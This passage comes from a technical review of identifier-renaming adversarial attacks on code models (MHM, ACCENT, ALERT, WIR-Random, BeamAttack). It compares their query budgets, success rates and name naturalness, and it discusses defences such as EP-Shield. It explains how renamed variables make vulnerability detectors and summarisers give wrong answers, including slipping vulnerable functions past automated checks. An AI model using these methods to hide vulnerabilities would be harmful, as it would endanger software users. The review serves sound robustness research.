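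Zhang and colleagues report no query counts, only that MHM took several hours and GeneticAttack several days. They also omit the maximum number of iterations and the number of candidate names, which would allow an estimate. In the algorithm as printed, the attacker draws a set of candidates but queries the model on only one of them, so each iteration uses one query. The printed algorithm also has no instruction to stop after the first success.

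The larger figures come from later work. Yang and colleagues ran MHM for up to 100 iterations with 30 candidates in each. If the attacker queries the model on every candidate, that allows

$$100 \times 30 = 3{,}000$$

queries per program. Yang and colleagues credit the 30 to the original paper, although that paper doesn't say how many candidates MHM used. They chose 100 iterations after a trial on 5% of their vulnerability detection test data, in which over 95% of the successful examples appeared before that point.

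This limit does not depend on how many identifiers the program has. For the program with 8 identifiers and 30 candidates each, working through the identifiers one at a time takes at most 240 queries, less than a tenth of MHM's limit. MHM can use more queries because the attacker can rename the same identifier repeatedly.

A log in Yang and colleagues' code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, shows this happening. In it, MHM-NS, their variant of MHM that draws from a list of more natural names, attacks a C function. The attack took 26 iterations and 713 queries, or about 27 per iteration, so the program was testing more than one candidate each time. It made 22 renamings to five variables. One of them went from `p` to `tp`, `up`, `point` and finally `a`, which fooled the model.

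Much of this effort barely changed the probability of the correct label, which was 0.599 at the start and 0.597 after 13 iterations. It was still 0.564 just before the last renaming lowered it below 0.5.

Failed attacks use even more queries. By the end of this successful attack, the running total was 10,114 queries and the success rate was 57%, which is consistent with four successes in seven attempts. That is an average of about 1,445 queries per program, twice as many as the successful attack needed. Seven programs are far too few for a reliable average, but the log shows how quickly failures can raise it.

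The logged decisions don't match the published formula either. Renaming `up` to `point` raised the correct label's probability from 0.562 to 0.597. The formula gives this change an acceptance probability of 0.92, but the logged value is 1.123. The program also rejected all four proposals with a logged value just below 1, although each had a more than 93% chance of acceptance under the formula. The code for at least this variant of MHM therefore seems to use a different rule from the one in the 2020 paper.

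The settings also vary. DrLC's script defaults to 20 iterations and 10 candidates, which allows 200 queries if it tests every candidate. With one query per iteration, as in the printed algorithm, the same settings would allow only about 20. A query count for "MHM" is hard to interpret without the settings and how many candidates the attacker tests in each iteration.

### Names that look out of place

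MHM picks names without considering what they mean. Zhang and colleagues say they treat all possible identifiers equally and don't look for similar ones, such as `cnt` for `count`. In the `buffer_empty` function, MHM renames the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while Yang and colleagues' attack renames it to `queue`.

The program works as before, but a developer would wonder why a buffer is called a command handler. Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to rate from 1 to 5 how natural the new names looked in 100 attacked functions. MHM's average was low, at 1.86 according to their results section and 2.18 according to their introduction.

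Yang and colleagues argue that a human reviewer would reject code with such odd names. That's a serious problem for someone trying to slip a vulnerable function into a project, but less so if only an automated checker reads the code. Developers can also use odd names to test their own models, since a model that changes its answer because of one relies too much on names, though it's harder to tell how often that model would fail on code people actually write. Yang and colleagues also note that a very long name breaks into many tokens, which can change the output of CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT considerably. Some of MHM's successes against such models may therefore depend on a name's length as well as its words.

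## Ranked identifiers and natural names, 2022

MHM picks both the identifier and its new name at random. Some attacks published in 2022 instead start with the identifiers that influence the model most, which should save queries. Some pick names that suit the surrounding code, which should make the changes harder for a reader to notice. ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues, does both.

### Which identifier to rename first

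Zeng and colleagues tested ranking separately from the choice of names. Their WIR-Random attack takes its name from Word Importance Rank, a method for attacking models that read English text. To compute the importance ranking, the attacker replaces each identifier in turn with the placeholder "UNK" (for "unknown"). For a classifier, the importance of identifier $v$ is

$$I(v) = C(x)[y] - C(x_{v \to \text{UNK}})[y],$$

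where $C(x)[y]$ is again the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose this is 0.90 for the original program. If hiding `buffer` lowers it to 0.60 and hiding `i` lowers it to 0.88, their scores are 0.30 and 0.02, so the attacker starts with `buffer`.

The attacker then tries several random words as the new name and keeps the one that comes closest to fooling the model. If the model still gives the right answer, the attacker moves on to the next identifier in the ranking.

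Zeng and colleagues leave the number of names per identifier as a setting. With $n$ identifiers and 30 names for each, an attack that fails uses one query per identifier for the ranking and 30 per identifier for the trials:

$$n + 30n = 31n.$$

For 8 identifiers, that's 8 queries to rank them and 240 to try 30 names for each, or 248 in total. Ranking all 8 takes about a quarter as many queries as trying 30 names for one, so it should save queries overall if it lets the attacker skip an identifier in more than about a quarter of programs.

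Ranking saved very few queries. Zeng and colleagues compared WIR-Random with an attack that uses random names in random order, on eight pre-trained models. Ranking reduced the average number of queries from 130.46 to 129.18 for vulnerability detection on Devign, and from 156.51 to 154.09 for summarisation. It also made little difference to how much the attacks hurt the models' performance. They suggest that order matters less in code than in English text because a program has fewer places to change.

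The choice of names mattered more. Zeng and colleagues also adapted attacks designed for English text, including one that takes suggestions from the language model BERT and one that allows only synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. These are the results for vulnerability detection, averaged over the eight models, whose accuracy was 62.2% before any attack:

| Order of identifiers | New names | Accuracy after attack | Average queries |
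|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 18.2% | 130 |
| Ranked | Random | 17.7% | 129 |
| Ranked | Suggested by BERT | 21.1% | 106 |
| Ranked | WordNet synonyms | 40.2% | 27 |
| Random | Random, more per identifier | 13.0% | 583 |

The synonym attack used by far the fewest queries, probably in part because many identifiers have few dictionary synonyms, but it was also the least effective. Trying more random names worked best, raising the share of correct answers that the attacker could overturn from about 71% to 79%, but it took many more queries. If the averages include failed attacks, each extra success took about 5,400 queries, compared with about 185 per success for the random attack that tried fewer names.

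Zeng and colleagues conclude that limiting an attack to words with similar meanings weakens it unnecessarily. The other attacks from 2022 have this limit because their designers also care how a person would judge the modified code.

### Names close in meaning

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, give a good reason for the limit when the model's task is to summarise code. Their example is a function, `avg_velocity`, that takes `distance` and `time` and returns one divided by the other. Renaming the function to `density` and its parameters to `mass` and `volume` leaves the calculation unchanged, but a person would now describe it differently, so a model that changes its summary hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

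Their attack, ACCENT, therefore looks for names close to the original. It uses word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the code in their datasets and compared names by the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each identifier, the attacker takes the five most similar names in the dataset that don't already appear in the program. If the name is a single letter, the attacker replaces it with another random letter instead.

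However, words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which can include opposites such as `start` and `end`.

In ACCENT, the attacker tests all five candidate names for each identifier before ranking the identifiers. The attacker renames one identifier at a time and notes which candidate lowers the summary's BLEU score most. An identifier's rank depends on that drop multiplied by the cosine similarity between the identifier's vector and a vector for the whole program, which comes from a separate model. The attacker then renames the top two or three identifiers together.

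For 8 identifiers, this method takes at most 8 × 5 = 40 queries, plus one to test the finished program. That is about a sixth of the 248 queries for WIR-Random with 30 names per identifier, because this method tries far fewer names.

ACCENT needs only the text that the victim model returns, so it is a label-only attack. But a summary gives the attacker more information than a yes-or-no answer. The attacker can score each new summary against a human-written reference to tell whether a name helped the attack, even if it didn't ruin the summary completely. This works only if the attacker has a reference summary for the program.

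Zhou and colleagues attacked five summarisation models. With two identifiers renamed per Java program, the BLEU scores were:

| Victim | Before attack | After MHM | After ACCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 | 20.54 | 13.08 |
| Transformer | 44.58 | 15.73 | 13.23 |
| Graph neural network | 39.41 | 16.89 | 16.44 |
| CSCG, trained to summarise and generate code | 42.39 | 13.46 | 8.85 |
| Rencos, which looks up similar code | 44.00 | 40.99 | 40.68 |

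ACCENT's advantage over MHM ranges from large on the LSTM to negligible on the graph network and Rencos. On Python, MHM lowered Rencos's score slightly more than ACCENT did. Renaming a third identifier hardly changed the results. For example, the Transformer's score on Java fell from 13.23 to 13.14.

Their "success rate" also differs from the usual measure. It is the percentage drop in BLEU multiplied by the share of altered programs that still compile. A rate of 70.32% on the Transformer therefore does not mean that the attack worked on 70% of programs.

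Part of the drop may not reflect worse summaries, because ACCENT renames methods as well as variables, and a model can lose points by repeating a new method name such as `delete`. The summary does get worse in one example, where ACCENT renames `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1`, and the Transformer's accurate description becomes the nonsensical "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)".

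The altered programs also worked against other models. Those made to attack the Transformer lowered the LSTM's score to 15.83, not far above the 13.08 that ACCENT reached by attacking the LSTM directly. An attacker with a surrogate model could therefore damage an LSTM summariser without querying it during the search. MHM's programs transferred almost as well, lowering the LSTM's score to 16.59, so the choice of names may contribute little to the transfer. DAMP's examples showed no significant transfer between models.

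### How ALERT finds candidate names

ALERT uses a language model to suggest names that fit the code. Both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT learned to fill in hidden tokens, so they can propose replacements for any part of a variable's name. For `index2dict`, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Split the name into the tokens `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. Run the language model to get likely replacements for each token in that position.
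3. Combine the replacements into complete names.
4. Run the model on the code with each new name, and compare the vectors for the new tokens with those for the original tokens.
5. Keep the names with the highest cosine similarity.

The comparison removes names that fit the code but mean something unrelated. Unlike ACCENT's word2vec vectors, these vectors depend on the surrounding code, so the same name can have different vectors in different programs.

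Yang and colleagues generate 60 names for each occurrence of a variable and keep the best 30. They then pool the names from all its occurrences and discard keywords and other illegal names. As they describe it, a variable that occurs several times could have more than 30 candidates.

None of this counts towards the query total, because the attacker runs a separate copy of CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT rather than the victim, but it still takes computing time. Yang and colleagues generate names with the pre-trained model that the victim was built from, so a real attacker doing the same would have to know or guess which model that was.

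### ALERT's two searches

ALERT starts with an importance ranking much like the one in WIR-Random, but it hides one occurrence of a variable at a time and adds up the changes. A variable that occurs often can therefore rank highly even if no single occurrence matters much. Taken literally, this method needs one query per occurrence, so ranking eight variables that each occur five times would take 40 queries instead of 8.

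The greedy pass then goes through the variables in order of importance. It tries each candidate name and stops as soon as one makes the model predict the wrong label. If none does, it keeps the name that lowers the correct label's probability most and continues with the next variable. It never goes back to a variable, so an early choice can rule out a better combination.

If the greedy pass fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of possible solutions by combining and altering them. Each solution, called a chromosome, lists every variable with its current name. Suppose a program has variables `a`, `b` and `c`, and the greedy pass found `x`, `y` and `z` to be their best replacements. The initial population contains three chromosomes, each with one variable renamed:

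| Chromosome | Name for `a` | Name for `b` | Name for `c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x` | `b` | `c` |
| 2 | `a` | `y` | `c` |
| 3 | `a` | `b` | `z` |

In each round, the algorithm creates 64 new chromosomes, each by crossover with 70% probability and by mutation otherwise. Crossover joins the first part of one chromosome to the last part of another. For example, taking the first two names from (`x`, `y`, `c`) and the last from (`x`, `b`, `z`) gives (`x`, `y`, `z`). Mutation picks one variable at random and gives it a random name from its list of candidates, so `x` might become `aa`.

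The algorithm scores each chromosome by its fitness,

$$\text{fitness}(x') = C(x)[y] - C(x')[y],$$

which is how far the new names lower the correct label's probability. It keeps the fittest chromosomes, as many as there are variables, and starts the next round. Since mutation can bring back names that the greedy pass rejected, the algorithm can find combinations that the greedy pass missed.

It runs for five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten. For 8 variables, that means 40 rounds of 64 chromosomes. Each one needs a query, which gives

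$$40 \times 64 = 2{,}560$$

queries, compared with 240 for a greedy pass over 30 candidates per variable. Even with only 8 queries for the ranking, the total is 2,808, and the genetic algorithm accounts for 91% of it.

For programs with two or more variables, the same settings allow ALERT 351 queries per variable. MHM's limit stays at 3,000, so a failed ALERT attack can use more queries than a failed MHM attack on a program with nine or more variables. Stopping early or skipping duplicate chromosomes would lower ALERT's total.

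In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a genetic search borrowed from research on English text also needed many queries, averaging 926 for vulnerability detection. It reduced the models' accuracy to 22.6%, while random renaming reduced it further, to 18.2%, with only 130 queries.

### ALERT's results

Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution. For the last task, the model has to identify which of 70 programmers wrote a Python program in Google's Code Jam competition. They compared ALERT with MHM-NS, the variant of MHM that draws from ALERT's own candidate names. The attack success rates were:

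| Task | Victim | MHM-NS | ALERT, greedy pass only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
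| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

Both attacks use the same names, so the comparison is a fair test of the search method, and ALERT has the higher success rate in all six cases. The comparison doesn't show that ALERT succeeds more often than the original MHM, which can use any name in its vocabulary. The authorship test set is also small, with 132 programs. The percentages fit a total of 109 attacked programs, so ALERT's lead of 16.5 points on CodeBERT amounts to 18 programs.

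Yang and colleagues report queries only relative to MHM-NS. The greedy pass used 82.57% fewer queries, and the full ALERT attack used 49.62% fewer. For every 100 queries MHM-NS made, the greedy pass made about 17 and full ALERT made about 50, so the genetic algorithm made roughly two-thirds of ALERT's queries.

The genetic algorithm added much less to the success rate than to the number of queries. Averaged over the six cases, MHM-NS succeeded on 27.6% of programs, the greedy pass on 38.2% and full ALERT on 43.9%. By a rough calculation, each success added by the genetic algorithm took about 13 times as many queries as a greedy success. The greedy pass alone also beat MHM-NS in all six cases, so it accounts for most of ALERT's improvement over MHM-NS in both success and queries.

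The results don't separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of testing a variable's candidates together and keeping the best. Since ranking made almost no difference in WIR-Random, the greedy choice of names may well matter more.

Yang and colleagues also used ALERT's output to retrain the victim models. The retrained CodeBERT models gave the right answer on 87.59% of the programs that had fooled the original ones, averaged over the three tasks. This is an easier test than attacking the retrained models again, as Zhang and colleagues did with MHM, because ALERT might still find new names that work.

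Two attacks from 2023 have confusingly similar names. CodeBERT-Attack uses CodeBERT to suggest replacements, as ALERT does. CodeAttack, by Jha and Reddy, also replaces tokens that aren't identifiers. Changing an operator, for example, can change what the program does, so CodeAttack's success rates aren't directly comparable with those of renaming attacks. Zeng and colleagues also use "CodeAttack" as the title of the algorithm behind WIR-Random.

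### Do ALERT's names look natural?

In the human study by Yang and colleagues, participants gave MHM's names low marks, while ALERT's averaged 3.95 out of 5 and MHM-NS's slightly less. Participants saw each altered function beside the original, with the changed names highlighted, and rated how strongly they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". They didn't know which attack had produced which version.

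The sample favoured easy cases, because Yang and colleagues included only functions of up to 200 tokens on which all three attacks succeeded and renamed at least one of the same variables. Functions that are longer or harder to attack may need more renamings or stranger names.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable verdict in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. They used GPT-4 to rate over 50,000 successful adversarial examples from ALERT, MHM, WIR-Random and Beam-Attack (a 2023 renaming attack), covering three victim models and three tasks. GPT-4 received the original and altered code, then judged whether the new names suited their roles and looked like something an experienced programmer would choose.

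ALERT scored 1.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.16 for MHM, 1.18 for WIR-Random and 2.33 for Beam-Attack. Both studies found ALERT's names more natural than MHM's, but their results differ on whether those names are natural enough to go unnoticed.

Mu and colleagues say that over 80% of examples from leading attacks such as ALERT are detectable, meaning they score 2 or less. For ALERT, the share was 91% to 92% on clone detection and 86% to 96% on vulnerability detection, but only 70% to 76% on summarisation.

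These figures overstate how easily someone would notice the changes in practice. GPT-4's prompt identified the adversarial version and included the original names, whereas a reviewer looking at new code usually has nothing to compare it with. A name can be a poor substitute for the original and still look ordinary on its own. The human study by Yang and colleagues has the same problem, since participants also saw both versions.

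Mu and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against those of six computer professionals. For ALERT's examples, GPT-4 matched the human score exactly 49% of the time and came within one point 90% of the time. For MHM's much odder names, it matched exactly 86% of the time. A one-point difference can decide whether an example counts as detectable, so GPT-4 is least reliable as a judge of ALERT, the attack in dispute. Mu and colleagues also treat p-values below 0.05 in a Mann-Whitney U test as evidence of agreement, but a low p-value in that test indicates that two sets of scores differ.

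They then built a defence called EP-Shield by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's ratings and corrections. EP-Shield rates the naturalness of code to detect attacks and replaces suspicious names with more sensible ones.

To measure false alarms, Mu and colleagues ran EP-Shield on 1,000 unaltered programs from each task. It gave a score of 2 or less to 3.9% of the programs for vulnerability detection, 6.1% for clone detection and 9.5% for summarisation. These rates are low, but the false alarms could still overwhelm a reviewer. If one program in 1,000 were adversarial, a 6% rate would mean about 60 false alarms for each attack, even if the detector caught every attack. The 80% figure comes from GPT-4, so it and these false-alarm rates describe different detectors.

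When EP-Shield replaced the names in ALERT's adversarial examples against CodeBERT, the model gave the right answer again for 98.9% of them on clone detection, 97.3% on vulnerability detection and 91.3% on summarisation. Even without the extra training, Qwen reached 80.5% on clone detection. Mu and colleagues didn't compare this with random renaming. That might also undo many attacks, because an adversarial example depends on particular names, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from making the names natural.

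EP-Shield also had some success against attacks and tasks absent from its training data. On authorship attribution, it restored the right answer for 76.9% of ALERT's examples against CodeBERT. An attacker who knows about the defence and uses only names that EP-Shield rates highly would be a harder test. Mu and colleagues propose using its ratings to constrain future attacks, and they prefer it to GPT-4 for this partly because of cost. They cite an average of over 2,000 queries per program for ALERT on clone detection and estimate that the same number of GPT-4 ratings would cost about $18.

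Their experiments also suggest how much success an attacker gives up for more natural names. On clone detection with CodeBERT, MHM succeeded on 36.59% of programs and ALERT on 11.07%, less than half the rate that Yang and colleagues had reported for ALERT. GPT-4's average naturalness ratings were 1.13 for MHM and 1.65 for ALERT. ALERT gained only half a point of naturalness while succeeding less than a third as often, though part of the gap in success may come from the search methods.

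## The 2023 comparison of five attacks, and BeamAttack

The papers that introduced ALERT and ACCENT each compared their attack with MHM, but they used different tasks, victim models and measures of success. Du and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same programs, along with WIR-Random and an attack that doesn't rename anything. They then used what they learned to build a new renaming attack, BeamAttack.

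### The set-up

The comparison covers clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation. The victim models are CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, which has the same encoder-decoder design as CodeT5. For each combination of task, victim and attack, Du and colleagues attacked up to 4,000 test programs, skipping any without identifiers and any the victim already got wrong.

Du and colleagues started with twelve published attacks. They excluded the white-box attacks and one that works only on whole classes, which left eight. They could directly reproduce four of these. The other four rewrite statements in similar ways, so they merged the common changes into a single attack, StyleTransfer. It swaps `for` and `while` loops, reorders independent statements, turns `switch` into `if`, and adds log statements, error handling or dead code. It generates up to 500 altered versions of each program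 and tries them on the victim model.

To make the renaming attacks comparable, Du and colleagues gave each of them 30 candidate names per identifier, except MHM, which got 30 per iteration and ran for up to 100 iterations. ACCENT changed the most from its original design, which tried five candidates per identifier and renamed two or three identifiers in total. The version in the comparison tries 30 and can rename every identifier.

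These are the averages over the nine combinations of task and victim:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average queries | Queries per success | Minutes per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,613.90 | 2,791 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 212.98 | 549 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 159.87 | 439 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,945.69 | 9,575 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 445.59 | 3,676 | 14.72 |

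The queries per success are the third column divided by the second, a calculation that works only if the averages include failed attacks. Du and colleagues don't say directly that they do, but StyleTransfer's results leave little doubt. On clone detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded on 0.42% of programs and averaged 498 queries, just under its limit of 500. The average could hardly be that high if it covered only successful attacks.

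The number of queries is a poor guide to running time. ACCENT made fewer queries than WIR-Random but took five times as long, and StyleTransfer was by far the slowest because it spends so long rewriting code. The time per query also varies by task. MHM took about 0.07 seconds per query when CodeGPT was detecting vulnerabilities and about 0.66 seconds when it was writing summaries, presumably because the model generates a summary one token at a time.

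### Easy tasks and early stopping

The results differ a lot by task. Each cell here gives the success rate and the average queries, averaged over the three victims:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6%; 1,988 | 37.3%; 2,274 | 90.6%; 580 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6%; 252 | 17.8%; 279 | 64.9%; 109 |
| ACCENT | 32.3%; 186 | 30.4%; 240 | 46.6%; 53 |
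| ALERT | 10.1%; 2,470 | 8.8%; 2,703 | 42.2%; 664 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5%; 498 | 18.9%; 413 | 17.0%; 426 |

All four renaming attacks succeeded most often on summarisation and also used the fewest queries there. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the average for summarisation included fewer long, failed searches.

This effect was large for MHM on CodeBERT. MHM failed on 52.9% of programs in clone detection and 6.2% in summarisation. If every failure used the full 3,000 queries, failures would have added 1,586 queries to the clone detection average and 186 to the summarisation average. That difference would account for 1,400 of the 1,489 queries separating the two averages. MHM also succeeded after fewer queries on summarisation, but this made much less difference.

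A low query count can therefore reflect a model that is easy to fool as much as an efficient attack. Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they generate text than when they classify code. Part of the gap may come from how they define success, since the summaries had low BLEU scores even before the attacks. The attacks can also rename the function itself, and a function's name is one of the best clues a summariser has.

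An attack's success also depends on the kind of change it makes. StyleTransfer almost never fooled a clone detector, which Du and colleagues suggest may be because the detectors' training data already contained similar rewrites. On vulnerability detection, however, it did slightly better than WIR-Random and more than twice as well as ALERT.

The success rate varied less between victim models than between tasks. Averaged over all tasks and attacks, it was 25.5% against CodeGPT, 35.9% against PLBART and 37.9% against CodeBERT.

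### Does a higher success rate cost more queries?

Du and colleagues report that attacks with higher success rates often need more queries. In their comparison, MHM had the highest success rate and made 1,614 queries, while ACCENT and StyleTransfer succeeded less often and made far fewer.

ALERT is an exception to this pattern. It used 21% more queries than MHM but succeeded about a third as often. Across the five averages, the correlation between success rate and queries is only 0.13, although five points are too few to measure it well.

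The study's introduction makes the stronger claim that the attack with the highest success rate usually makes the most queries. This is true in only one of the nine combinations, summarisation with PLBART. ALERT made the most queries in the other eight and never had the highest success rate. ACCENT had the highest success rate in two combinations, both with PLBART. On clone detection, for example, it succeeded on 51.64% of programs with 157 queries, while MHM succeeded on 45.89% with 2,040.

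Comparing MHM with WIR-Random gives better evidence of a trade-off, since both use random names. MHM's success rate was 19 percentage points higher, but it made 7.6 times as many queries. So a longer search can find renamings that a short one misses, but each additional success took about 7,350 queries, compared with 549 per success for WIR-Random.

ALERT also searches for a long time but doesn't get the same benefit, probably because it uses only names that suit the code. Its greedy pass fails on most programs, and after each failure it runs the genetic algorithm. Yang and colleagues had found that ALERT needed half as many queries as MHM-NS, but MHM-NS had to use ALERT's names. In the 2023 comparison, MHM could use any name in its vocabulary, so it succeeded more often and could stop sooner.

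The limits that the designers set also explain much of the difference in query counts. WIR-Random needs at most 31 queries per identifier. It averaged 283 queries on vulnerability detection with CodeGPT, so those programs must have had at least nine identifiers on average. For a program with nine, the limits are:

| Attack | Most queries for 9 identifiers |
|---|---|
| ALERT | about 3,159 |
| MHM | 3,000 |
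| StyleTransfer | 500 |
| WIR-Random | 279 |
| ACCENT | about 279 |

The averages follow the same order. Giving each attack 30 candidates made the choice of names more comparable, but MHM still had more than ten times WIR-Random's query budget. Du and colleagues didn't stop every attack after the same number of queries, so their results can't show which one would succeed most often with, say, 250.

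Du and colleagues found that queries and running time rose with the number of identifiers on all three tasks, and that success rates generally rose too. More identifiers give an attacker more combinations to try, but in ALERT and WIR-Random they also raise the limit on queries, so some of the extra success may come from searching for longer. Averages from a dataset of long functions also aren't directly comparable with those from a dataset of short functions, because longer functions usually have more identifiers.

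### Success and naturalness

Du and colleagues also report a trade-off between success and naturalness. They measured naturalness by the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of characters edited, and the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for the original and altered programs. On average, ALERT did best on every measure except the share of tokens changed, where ACCENT did. MHM and WIR-Random changed the most and had the lowest similarity.

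Du and colleagues suggest that MHM may succeed so often because its odd names produce code unlike anything the model saw in training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The share of identifiers changed is supposed to describe successful adversarial examples, but the published numbers don't fit that definition. On Juliet, a second vulnerability dataset that Du and colleagues used later in the study, ALERT changed 0.05% of identifiers when attacking CodeBERT. A successful attack has to rename at least one identifier, so the successfully attacked programs would need an average of 2,000 identifiers or more. The calculation almost certainly includes failed attacks, which count as changing nothing. This gives an attack that rarely works a low rate of change, which makes ALERT look better than it should in this comparison.

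Cosine similarity also barely separates good results from bad ones. Du and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between CodeGPT and the other victim models, but it is probably too small for a reader to notice. The averages are 0.9701 for CodeGPT, 0.9715 for PLBART and 0.9716 for CodeBERT.

### Identifiers in `for` and `if` statements

To find out which identifiers are worth attacking, Du and colleagues limited MHM and WIR-Random to identifiers that appear in one type of statement. They attacked CodeBERT and allowed one or three renamings per program. MHM's success rates with up to three were:

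| Identifiers taken from | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 17.90% | 19.81% | 88.81% |
| `for` | 26.05% | 18.40% | 35.14% |
| `if` | 23.37% | 21.07% | 32.40% |
| `try` | 23.89% | 15.24% | 30.77% |
| `throw` | 13.39% | 7.37% | 27.12% |
| `return` | 11.26% | 10.60% | 29.77% |

Renaming one identifier was often enough for an attack to succeed. Changing one from the method's name or parameters ruined 61.32% of summaries, and changing one from a `for` statement made the clone detector give the wrong answer on 16.11% of programs.

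According to the abstract, renaming identifiers within `for` and `if` statements is the most effective. This fits the clone detection results reasonably well, although `try` does slightly better than `if` there. It doesn't fit summarisation, where the method's name and parameters matter far more than anything else. On vulnerability detection, `if` is the most effective with MHM, but with WIR-Random the method's name and parameters (5.70%), `for` (5.64%) and `if` (5.47%) are almost tied.

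The differences may also have causes other than the type of statement. Each row covers only the programs that contain that statement, and only 741 of the 4,000 clone detection programs have a `for` statement with identifiers to attack. Those programs may be easier to attack. The statements also contain different numbers of identifiers. Going from one renaming to three raised MHM's success rate on clone detection from 16.11% to 26.05% for `for`, but only from 11.08% to 11.26% for `return`, probably because many `return` statements contain a single identifier.

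Renaming a variable from a `for` statement also changes it in any `if` or `return` statements that use it. The experiment therefore uses statement type only to choose which identifiers to rename, and it doesn't show that the model pays special attention to loops.

### How BeamAttack works

BeamAttack uses these results to decide the order in which it renames identifiers. It then uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once instead of only the best one so far. The number it keeps, $k$, is 2 for clone detection, 3 for vulnerability detection and 5 for summarisation.

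1. Group the identifiers by the type of statement they appear in, and put the groups in order for the task. For clone detection the order is `for`, `if`, `try`, method name and parameters, `throw`, `return`, then everything else.
2. For each identifier in the first group, use CodeBERT to find the 30 most similar names that fit the code. Query the victim on each one and keep the name that lowers the correct label's probability most. This gives one new version of the program per identifier.
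3. Keep the $k$ best versions from this round and the previous one, and repeat step 2 on each of them.
4. When a round brings no improvement or the group reaches its limit, take the $k$ surviving versions to the next group.
5. After the last group, search once more over all the identifiers that have been renamed so far.

The attack stops as soon as any version fools the victim. For summaries, it looks for the lowest BLEU score instead of the lowest probability.

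An example with invented numbers shows why keeping two versions can help. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and a `for` statement contains `i`, `n` and `total`. The best new name for `i` lowers the probability to 0.70, the best for `n` lowers it to 0.75, and the best for `total` lowers it to 0.85. A greedy search keeps only the version with `i` renamed. If the next renaming lowers the probability to 0.60, the model still gives the right answer. BeamAttack also keeps the version with `n` renamed. If renaming `total` in that version lowers the probability to 0.45, the attack succeeds.

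This takes more queries than a greedy pass. With four identifiers in a group and $k = 2$, the first round uses 4 × 30 = 120 queries. Each of the two versions kept then has three identifiers left, so the second round uses 2 × 3 × 30 = 180. The last two rounds use 120 and 60. The total is 480 queries, compared with 120 for a greedy pass over the same four identifiers.

To save queries on less promising groups, BeamAttack limits the rounds for each group to its number of identifiers times a weight. The most important group has a weight of 1, and the others have lower weights in proportion to their success rates in the earlier experiment. For example, a group of five identifiers with a weight of 0.43 would get two rounds instead of five.

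The final search lets BeamAttack return to identifiers it has already renamed, which ALERT's greedy pass never does.

Du and colleagues illustrate the attack with a Java function that reads a value from a cookie without checking it properly. This creates a path traversal vulnerability, which can let an outsider reach files they shouldn't. BeamAttack starts with the identifiers in the `if` statements, where such checks often happen. It changes the model's prediction by renaming `cookies` to `Cooks`, `param` to `ram`, `bar` to `ban` and `foundit` to `foundait`, among others. ALERT renames some of the same variables but not `cookies`. The example suggests that starting with `if` statements is sensible, though few developers would choose a name like `foundait`.

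### BeamAttack against ALERT

Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT because both get their names from CodeBERT. They added a second dataset for each task, which made 18 experiments in all. These are the results for CodeBERT, with the success rate followed by the average queries:

| Task | Dataset | ALERT | BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | BigCloneBench | 14.48%; 2,264 | 22.43%; 1,993 |
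| Clone detection | Google Code Jam | 6.85%; 4,009 | 11.84%; 4,702 |
| Vulnerability detection | OWASP | 4.23%; 2,719 | 5.04%; 1,957 |
| Vulnerability detection | Juliet | 0.14%; 1,872 | 0.17%; 1,176 |
| Summarisation | CodeSearchNet | 48.58%; 566 | 51.46%; 372 |
| Summarisation | TL-CodeSum | 31.87%; 517 | 44.23%; 602 |

BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 experiments and used fewer queries in 15. Some of the differences in success rate were tiny. On Juliet, which has fewer than 3,000 test programs, rates of 0.14% and 0.17% amount to about four and five successes.

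On average, BeamAttack used 1,690 queries per program, 11.98% fewer than ALERT's 1,920. Du and colleagues report a 20.85% improvement in success rate, but this is relative to ALERT's rate. The average rose from about 21.5% to 26%. In their conclusion, they give slightly different improvements, 21.30% for success and 14.62% for efficiency, and don't explain the difference.

With both gains combined, BeamAttack needed roughly 6,500 queries per success, compared with about 8,900 for ALERT. Making fewer queries didn't always save time. On Google Code Jam with CodeGPT, BeamAttack made slightly fewer queries than ALERT but took 5.73 minutes per program, compared with ALERT's 2.77. One likely reason is that BeamAttack generates new candidate names each time the program changes, which takes computing time but doesn't query the victim model.

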